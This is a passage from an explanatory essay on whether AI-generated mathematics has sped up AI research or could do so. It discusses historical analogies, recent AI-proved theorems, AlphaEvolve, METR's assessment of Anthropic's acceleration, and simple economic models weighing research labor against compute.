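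Both have a point, and they disagree mostly about where effort would be most useful. Theorists have a practical reason to try working on data. Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better model recipes did, and developers still choose data largely by trial and error. If theorists could predict even roughly which pages would help, they would improve one of the largest known sources of progress. So far they have derived a few exponents from the statistics of text, but developers can't use these to decide which pages to keep.

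### Steam engines and aircraft

Simon and colleagues, like LeCun, point to steam engines and airplanes as cases where theory came late. They note that thermodynamics later explained much more than engines, and that aerodynamics improved aircraft and helped explain how birds fly.

The details of these histories show what a theory that pays off looks like. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. In modern terms, Carnot's result limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

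maximum efficiency = 1 − cold temperature / hot temperature

Both temperatures here are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150 °C (423 kelvins) and surroundings at 30 °C (303 kelvins), the limit on efficiency is 28%. Better valves or pistons can't take an engine past that limit, so an engineer who wants more has to widen the gap between the temperatures. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s, although he had to change the design considerably to make it run.

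Aerodynamic theory became useful sooner. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 on wings whose shapes they had tested in a homemade wind tunnel, and by about 1918 Ludwig Prandtl could calculate how a wing's span affects its drag. In 1935 Adolf Busemann proposed sweeping wings back for supersonic flight, twelve years before a pilot first broke the sound barrier in level flight. Sweep helps because drag depends mostly on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles. When a plane with wings swept back by 35 degrees flies at 90% of the speed of sound, that part of the flow moves at only about 74% of the speed of sound. Designers of fast jets adopted swept wings, which nobody was likely to discover by making small changes to slow aircraft.

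If deep learning is on the same path, theory should begin to do similar things for it. One sign is already visible in how engineers use small tests to plan large systems. In the Imbue interview, Simon compares muP to the corrections bridge builders make when they test a scale model. Doubling every dimension of a bridge makes it eight times as heavy but gives its supports only four times the cross-section, so the stress doubles. A builder who knows this can still learn from the model, and muP provides a similar correction for wider networks.

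Deep learning has no equivalent yet of Carnot's limit. Scaling laws include a loss that no model can remove, but engineers estimate it by fitting a curve and can't use it to identify hopeless designs. Learning theory also hasn't produced a new design comparable to the swept wing. Muon's update rule and DeepSeek's constraint on mixing are useful, but they changed parts of existing systems. Diffusion models are more like a new design, but their mathematics came from physics and statistics, not from an understanding of how networks learn.

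The history of other technologies doesn't settle whether theory will catch up with practice in deep learning. More than a century passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Carnot's theory of heat engines, but only about fifteen years between the Wright brothers' flight and Prandtl's wing calculations. By 2026 the deep learning era was about fourteen years old. Steam and flight were also chosen as examples because theory eventually proved useful there. In 1986 physicists discovered materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures, and more than thirty years later they still had no agreed explanation.

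The comparison also depends on whether the details average out. The commenter who wants a theory of data notes that almost any large collection of molecules will behave like a gas, whereas the strength of a piece of metal can depend on tiny flaws in that piece. Stable training may resemble the gas, since the same scaling rules work for many networks and data sets. What a model can do after training probably depends much more on the particular text it learned from, and a theory of average behavior may explain less of that. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. Two of these are predicting scaling exponents before training and working out what makes a good optimizer, and solving either would make a noticeable difference to engineers.

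## Has AI's new strength in mathematics sped up AI research so far?

Until recently, theorems about learning were scarce, because few people can prove them and each one may take months. In 2026 AI systems made proofs easy to produce in large numbers. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic, a leading laboratory, began to improve its models about twice as fast as before. So far there is little evidence that the proofs contributed to this speedup.

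### The new theorems

The largest batch of results came on October 6, 2026, with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 open problems and solved or made progress on 372 (9%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about the same, a laboratory with a thousand precisely stated questions about training could try them all for a million dollars or less.

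Several of the results sound relevant to AI because they are about optimization or fast computation. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is intractable. Training a network is also an optimization problem, but engineers have trained far larger networks since Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-neuron network is intractable in the worst case.

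Another result is a faster Fourier transform, a common operation in signal processing. For *n* values, the running time falls from about *n* log *n* to *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999. On a billion values, that saves less than one part in a trillion of the running time, even if the new method adds no overhead.

In November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming means choosing quantities to maximize a total, such as profit, within limits, such as the material available. The number of arithmetic steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm grows moderately with the number of quantities and limits, and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

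People were already solving linear programs without such a guarantee. The simplex method, from 1947, can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, but it usually finishes quickly. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first proof that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but the ellipsoid method he used was too slow in practice to replace simplex. The new algorithm may turn out to be faster, but engineers don't train neural networks by linear programming.

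An AI-assisted result from June 2026 is closer to how networks learn. It gives the worst-case complexity of the Kaczmarz algorithm, a 1937 method for solving linear equations that is also the earliest known example of stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm corrects a guess to satisfy one equation at a time. Suppose the equations are *x* + *y* = 4 and *x* − *y* = 2, and the first guess is (0, 0). The nearest point that satisfies the first equation is (2, 2). From there, the nearest point that satisfies the second is (3, 1), which solves both. If the two equations were almost the same, the guess would take many small steps to approach the answer. But the theorem covers the worst case for linear equations, and a network's loss surface is very different.

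Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote three days after the October release that he knew of no direct practical implications of its results. He thinks that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could put them to many uses, some of them practical.

Understanding them will take work. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. A few weeks is also a short time for any theorem to reach practice. Diffusion models took five years to produce good images after they were derived, although Muon set a speedrun record within about two weeks of the paper behind it.

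### A faster way to multiply matrices

The new result on matrix multiplication has the most obvious connection to AI, because most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

On October 2, OpenAI released a proof that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Several mathematicians then re-proved it in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. On November 24, OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

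The largest Llama 3 model is 16,384 numbers wide, so a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns is a realistic example. If we ignore constant factors, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 4.4 trillion | 1 |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 680 billion | 6.5-fold |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 9.8 billion | 450-fold |
| OpenAI (2026) | 2.25 | 3.0 billion | 1,450-fold |

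A real 1,450-fold saving would transform the economics of AI. But by the same arithmetic, engineers could have had a 450-fold saving in 2024, and they still train networks almost entirely with the textbook method and rarely use even Strassen's.

One reason is the constant factor. If the new method takes K × *n*^2.25 multiplications, it beats the textbook method at this size only when K is below 1,450. With a K of one million, the two methods would break even at 100 million rows, and a single matrix of that size would fill 20 million gigabytes. Memory traffic is another obstacle. A leading AI processor in 2023 could do roughly 10¹⁵ operations and move roughly 3 trillion bytes a second. At this size, the textbook method needs 8.8 trillion additions and multiplications, which would take such a chip about 9 milliseconds. Reading the two matrices and writing the answer, at two bytes per number,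 would take about half a millisecond. So even if the arithmetic took no time, the chip would finish only about 16 times sooner. A fast method also creates many intermediate matrices, which the chip has to store and read back.

Numerical error is another problem. Fast methods save multiplications by adding entries together first and subtracting the unwanted parts later. If the chip keeps three significant digits, slightly more than some common training formats do, adding 1.23 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0 instead of 1.23. Such errors can build up over many rounds. Maier concludes that the new exponent would not change practical computing.

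The November theorem also shows that any exact method needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so no future exact method can reduce the number of these operations by more than about 2,900-fold at this size. Unlike Carnot's limit for heat engines, this limit is too far from what real machines achieve to guide engineers.

### AlphaEvolve

AI had sped up matrix multiplication in practice a year earlier, using a different method. In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system for improving programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

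One of its tasks was to speed up a kernel, the low-level code that a chip runs for a single operation. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. A chip's fastest memory is too small for whole matrices, so the kernel multiplies them tile by tile, and the best way to cut them depends on their shapes. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the tiles. Novikov's team collected matrix shapes from real use, had AlphaEvolve search for a rule that made the kernel faster on half of them, and tested the result on the other half.

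The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so even a large improvement to it had a small effect overall. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the field gains 1% about every two days. The saving in labor may have mattered more, because engineers had needed months to tune kernels like this and AlphaEvolve needed days. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers.

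AlphaEvolve chose the winning kernel by running the candidates on real hardware and keeping the fastest, not by applying a theorem. Engineers have long worked this way, and the language model added more candidates to test.

AlphaEvolve also produced new mathematics. Strassen's method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles 4-by-4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues soon found one with 48 that doesn't require complex numbers. Since 16,384 is 4⁷, applying such a scheme seven times over to the matrices in the example would take 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. But it has the same problems with memory and rounding that keep engineers from using Strassen's method. The 1% saving for Gemini came from the tiling rule, which leaves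 the textbook arithmetic unchanged.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research overall comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and took no payment, though the company gave them free use of its models. The internal data they saw included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

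They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of their case relies mostly on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, or that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

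METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it calls substantially uncertain, and that other factors played a part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone, which is close to 2^0.8. The other factors would then account for a speedup of about 1.15.

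Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the analysis of what might slow progress, although METR could publish its conclusion that it saw no clear bottleneck.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version added that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 overall, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at doubled progress, provided AI is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating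 AI research right now*, argues that the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past an early-warning threshold.

### Did proofs or theory contribute?

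Anthropic has described programming more fully than AI's other contributions to its research. It reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of this code, and the engineer directs and reviews it. The growth began in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in, and accelerated in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

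Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the same figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have still more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Asking employees has not answered the question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

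Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers three possible sources of the speedup: more help with coding than he had expected, AI that is better at research, or something else. In an earlier version, he also wrote that progress had partly just become easier, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. Coding and reinforcement learning don't need new theorems. Being better at research might well include being better at theory, but it could equally mean designing and running experiments well.

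OpenAI's manuscripts can't have caused Anthropic's acceleration, which began in late 2025. OpenAI published them about a year later, in October 2026, near the end of METR's investigation.

Mathematical skill could still have helped in less visible ways. A researcher might ask a model how a learning rate should change with batch size, or ask it to find the mistake in a derivation, and never publish the answer. Progress in mathematics and in AI research may also have a common cause. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers covers both mathematics and programming, so the same training could have made models better at proofs and at the coding that speeds up research. In that case, mathematical ability and AI research would have advanced together even if researchers never used a proof.

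Because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, the public record can't show that theory played no part. A calculation that improved the training of large models could help a competitor, so Anthropic would have had good reason to remove it.

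## Would superhuman mathematics speed AI research?

Superhuman mathematics is the ability to prove or refute well-posed statements better than the best human mathematicians. It could speed up AI research in three ways. AI systems could prove theorems that lead directly to better algorithms. They could develop theory that predicts the results of experiments, so researchers need to run fewer. Training on mathematics could also make a model better at reasoning in general, including about code and experiments.

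### A formula for research progress

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, describes AI research as trying ideas to see which ones work. As Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, people need compute to test their ideas, and the compute is wasted if they have no good ideas to test. He represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

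progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes work done by AI. Research compute is the compute used for experiments, not for training the final model. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast, while quadrupling labor alone makes it about 2.15 times as fast.

Greenblatt's exponents are guesses. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he says 0.7 and 0.3 are also plausible, in either order, and he trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold. The formula covers better algorithms, which he thinks account for two thirds of AI progress. He attributes the other third to larger training runs.

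Tadepalli uses the formula to argue that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, whereas METR estimated about 80%. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and part of the speedup then comes from that compute.

### Instant mathematics or fewer experiments

Suppose that mathematics takes up 10% of research labor and AI makes it instant. Researchers can then do the same work in 90% of the time, which is like having 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as much labor. If progress scales with labor to the power of 0.55, it speeds up by about 6%, since 1.11^0.55 is 1.06.

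If theory let researchers learn as much from half as many experiments, the effect would be like doubling research compute. Progress would speed up by about 37%, since 2^0.45 is 1.37. With Greenblatt's other exponents, the gain from instant mathematics is between 3% and 8%, and the gain from halving experiments is between 23% and 62%.

Labor has the larger exponent in the formula, so the difference between the two gains comes from how much labor and experiments each change. Mathematics is probably a small part of what AI researchers do, while experiments use nearly all of their research compute. AI would have to make 43% of research labor instant to match the 37% gain from saving experiments. Theory would have to save only 12% of experiments to match the 6% gain from faster mathematics.

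Either gain is small compared with what a dramatic acceleration would take. Greenblatt calculates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about 5.3 times as much labor, so AI would have to make about 81% of the work instant. Cotra suggests that doubling the pace may now take around 10 times as much labor, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For the same reason, a one-time gain from mathematics would gradually fade.

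The 10% share is an assumption. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but published only totals.

That paper also suggests a way in which 6% could be too low. The calculation assumes that researchers need every kind of work in fixed proportions, so mathematics beyond the usual share is worth nothing. Tadepalli assumes instead that one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. If AI supplies unlimited work on a share α of the tasks, and people do the rest, research labor is effectively multiplied by at most

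(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. For α = 0.1, the limit is 1.11 when σ is 0, 1.31 when it is 0.61, and 1.86 when it is 0.83. Putting these limits into Greenblatt's formula gives gains of 6%, 16% and 41%. These gains are only a rough guide, because Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments.

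If researchers could replace a lot of other work with mathematics, unlimited theorems might help as much as halving the number of experiments. The history of deep learning suggests that they can't easily make this replacement. Theorists had proved many theorems about generalization, but engineers still had to train two networks to find out which was better.

### If compute becomes the bottleneck

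In Greenblatt's formula, enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of compute. A less forgiving version is

progress = 1 / (0.55/labor + 0.45/research compute)

with both inputs measured relative to today's. Even unlimited labor can then speed up progress only 1/0.45, or 2.2, times. The two cases come out like this:

| | Mathematics instant | Experiments halved |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 6% | 37% |
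| Poor substitution, today's mix | 6% | 29% |
| Poor substitution, after labor has grown tenfold | 1% | 80% |

The choice of formula makes little difference at today's mix of labor and compute, but it matters a great deal once AI has made research labor abundant. Researchers are then mostly waiting for experiments, so a theory that halves the number of experiments they need helps more than instant mathematics, which saves only labor.

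It is unclear how well labor can replace compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies economists' estimates from the wider economy and finds that the maximum speedup in software progress from unlimited labor is between 2-fold and 100-fold. But such limits depend on the starting point. The same formula, applied to a company with one slow researcher, could imply that hiring more people would at most double the company's speed.

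Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well compute and labor substitute for each other in AI research, using what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on each from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute by the number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58, so the two appeared to substitute well (anything above 1 does). When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best models, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

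They can't tell from their data which of these results is right. They had only 27 observations and, lacking better information, assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme assumption, for simplicity, that algorithmic progress depends on experiments alone. If that were true, instant mathematics wouldn't speed up algorithmic progress unless it also reduced the need for experiments.

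### Getting more from small experiments

Whitfill and Wu's second measure includes a number that theory could change. They count a company's experiments as

*x* × research compute / training compute

where *x* is the benefit of learning from smaller models. With research compute at a third of training compute, a company that can learn only from full-size runs can afford a third of one. If it can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000 and it can afford 333. Whitfill and Wu keep *x* fixed, but muP raised it for one kind of question by letting engineers tune learning rates on narrow models.

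Small experiments are misleading when an idea's value depends on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the gain from mixture-of-experts layers rises from 1.1 in runs of 10²⁰ operations to 4 in runs of 10²⁵. Testing at the larger size takes 100,000 times as much computation, so a theory that predicted how gains change with scale would be useful even if it didn't explain why the layers help.

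Such a theory would not replace every kind of experiment. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data instead of new algorithms, and theorists can't yet calculate which web pages will help a model. Suppose half of research compute goes to testing data, and theory halves only the compute needed for everything else. The company then needs 75% as much compute as before, and progress speeds up by about 14% instead of 37%.

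### Fast research without theorems

Patel expects AI to transform AI research without much help from theory. He thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and his main evidence is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours.

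He attributes the recent results to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. These strengths help most on well-scoped problems with clear criteria for success. He thinks such problems matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, while an AI laboratory wants a method that trains a better model, even if nobody understands it.

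Shazeer found his gated neurons by testing variants and keeping what worked, and the NanoGPT contestants found most of their speedup the same way. If progress comes mainly from such testing, an AI system that can run experiments around the clock should be good at research. So even if theory contributed little to deep learning, that is no reason to expect AI systems to make slow progress.

Patel treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI development, because the same skills produce proofs in one field and better training methods in the other. If so, those skills speed up the research, rather than the theorems themselves. He also reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It is unclear exactly what that share measures, but it is not a count of theorems.

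The comparison with mathematics is weaker for checking answers, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing an idea about training requires training a model. At the speedrun's record pace, one eight-processor machine could test 4,000 ideas, about as many as the open problems that OpenAI's model tried, in about four days. Testing them all on models as large as the leading ones would far exceed any company's budget. Patel's argument is therefore strongest where small tests can be trusted, and theory could help make those tests more reliable.

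AI researchers might also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples up to a certain height. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but progress then slows unless its reach keeps growing.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. In a METR note (2026), two of them call the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the calculation and say that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

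### Proving answers and finding questions

Cunningham and colleagues mention AI's lack of "taste", or judgment about what is worth trying, as one reason people could remain necessary. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about mathematics in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. He writes that computers first took over calculation and then the routine manipulation of formulas, and that AI is now taking over proof, but that people are still needed to ask good questions and open new fields.

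He points out that a single line of a mathematics journal could hold more different statements than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by checking them in turn. He also measures how much of a theorem's information comes from the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question already contains 199 of them, and the proof adds only the last one.

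Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. That is a fair point about what proof alone can achieve, but people had stated that problem precisely long before the AI worked on it. Nobody has yet given a similarly precise statement of the question of why networks generalize on photographs.

A superhuman prover in 2016 could not have helped theorists explain generalization by the range of functions a class of networks can fit. The random-label experiments showed that even the best possible bound of that kind would have been useless, because that range was the wrong quantity to study. With muP, by contrast, much of the answer follows from simple algebra once someone asks how to widen a network so that every layer keeps learning.

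*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes the same experience in pure mathematics. Bessis, a mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, writes that the proof of what he considers his second-best theorem takes only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

So the ability that Ord finds missing is largely the one that a theory of deep learning needs. One exception is speculative decoding, which needed a rule that preserves one set of probabilities while drawing from another. A good prover could have worked on the problem as soon as someone stated it. AI could also have checked the convergence proof for Adam and found the error years earlier, though engineers would probably have kept using Adam.

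An AI may also learn to ask good questions more easily in deep learning than in pure mathematics. Ord notes that there is no good benchmark for mathematical questions, and therefore no obvious way to reward an AI for asking them. A theory of training can make numerical predictions about runs that weren't used to develop it, so a laboratory could reward a model for proposing formulas that predict those runs well. This would use a lot of compute, and the winning formula might fit the results without explaining them, though even such a formula could reduce the number of experiments needed.

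### Does mathematical training carry over?

Training AI on mathematics could speed up research even if nobody used the resulting theorems, because it could make AI more useful for other research tasks. Raising productivity by 11% on every task would add as much labor as making a tenth of the work instant.

Ord doubts that AI systems learned to ask good questions just by learning to prove things, but says there is very little evidence either way. The evidence on other skills is mixed. In 2025 Yang Chen and colleagues at Nvidia used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models' scores on a programming benchmark rose by 6.8 and 5.8 points.

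Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models that year and found that most that had improved at mathematics gained little in other areas. In their controlled experiments, models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks, while models that imitated worked solutions often got worse at them. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found that training in other subjects improved models at mathematics, programming and science, but that skills such as simulation and reading tables improved mainly with direct practice.

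These models were much smaller and weaker than those laboratories use in 2026, and the tests had known answers. Doing well on a programming exercise is also different from deciding which experiment to run next. Leading developers train their models on mathematics and programming together, so outsiders can't tell from the finished models what the mathematics contributed. A laboratory could find out by training two copies of a model with the same compute, leaving mathematics out of one, and giving both the same research projects. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

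Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI will improve narrowly, for example at optimizing AI research benchmarks, without improving as much at other valuable work. Progress in mathematics could be similarly narrow, with models proving harder theorems but getting no better at choosing experiments.

### What cheap proofs could change

Few people have worked on the theory that engineers use. A handful of researchers developed muP, building on the work of perhaps a few dozen others. A proof could take any of them months, so they had good reason to choose problems they expected to solve. If AI can produce a proof by the next day for a few hundred dollars, a theorist can try a hundred definitions of complexity and drop the ones that don't help. Good questions may also become easier to find, because people often learn that a question is bad by trying to answer it.

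Bessis never wrote down what he calls his best theorem, and he never submitted the paper containing his second-best, partly because he balked at writing hundreds of pages of routine detail. AI could now do much of that work. Deep learning theorists may have abandoned promising ideas for similar reasons, though abandoned work leaves little record.

Engineers could also use AI-generated proofs differently from theorists, by designing networks around what can be proved. DeepSeek designed its residual connections to meet the assumption of a stability theorem. An engineer with an AI mathematician could ask for a similar guarantee for every new component and change the design until one exists. This wouldn't require a mathematical description of natural data, because the guarantee concerns the network and not the text it learns from. But stability is only part of what makes a design good, so the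 engineer would still have to train the model to see whether it learned more.

Superhuman mathematics would speed AI research, as optimists expect, if theory began to replace large experiments. For instance, a laboratory might stop testing designs in its largest trial runs because calculations from small models had correctly predicted the results several times. Theorems could also matter more directly if mathematics made up a large share of research labor or could substitute well for other research work.

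The skeptics would be right if proofs kept getting easier to produce but laboratories still had to run as many experiments for each improvement as before. That is likely if most gains come from data and nobody finds a useful mathematical description of it. Patel could be right in that case too, if small tests are reliable enough for AI researchers to find improvements faster than the easy ones run out. If the tests are unreliable, even excellent AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for compute.
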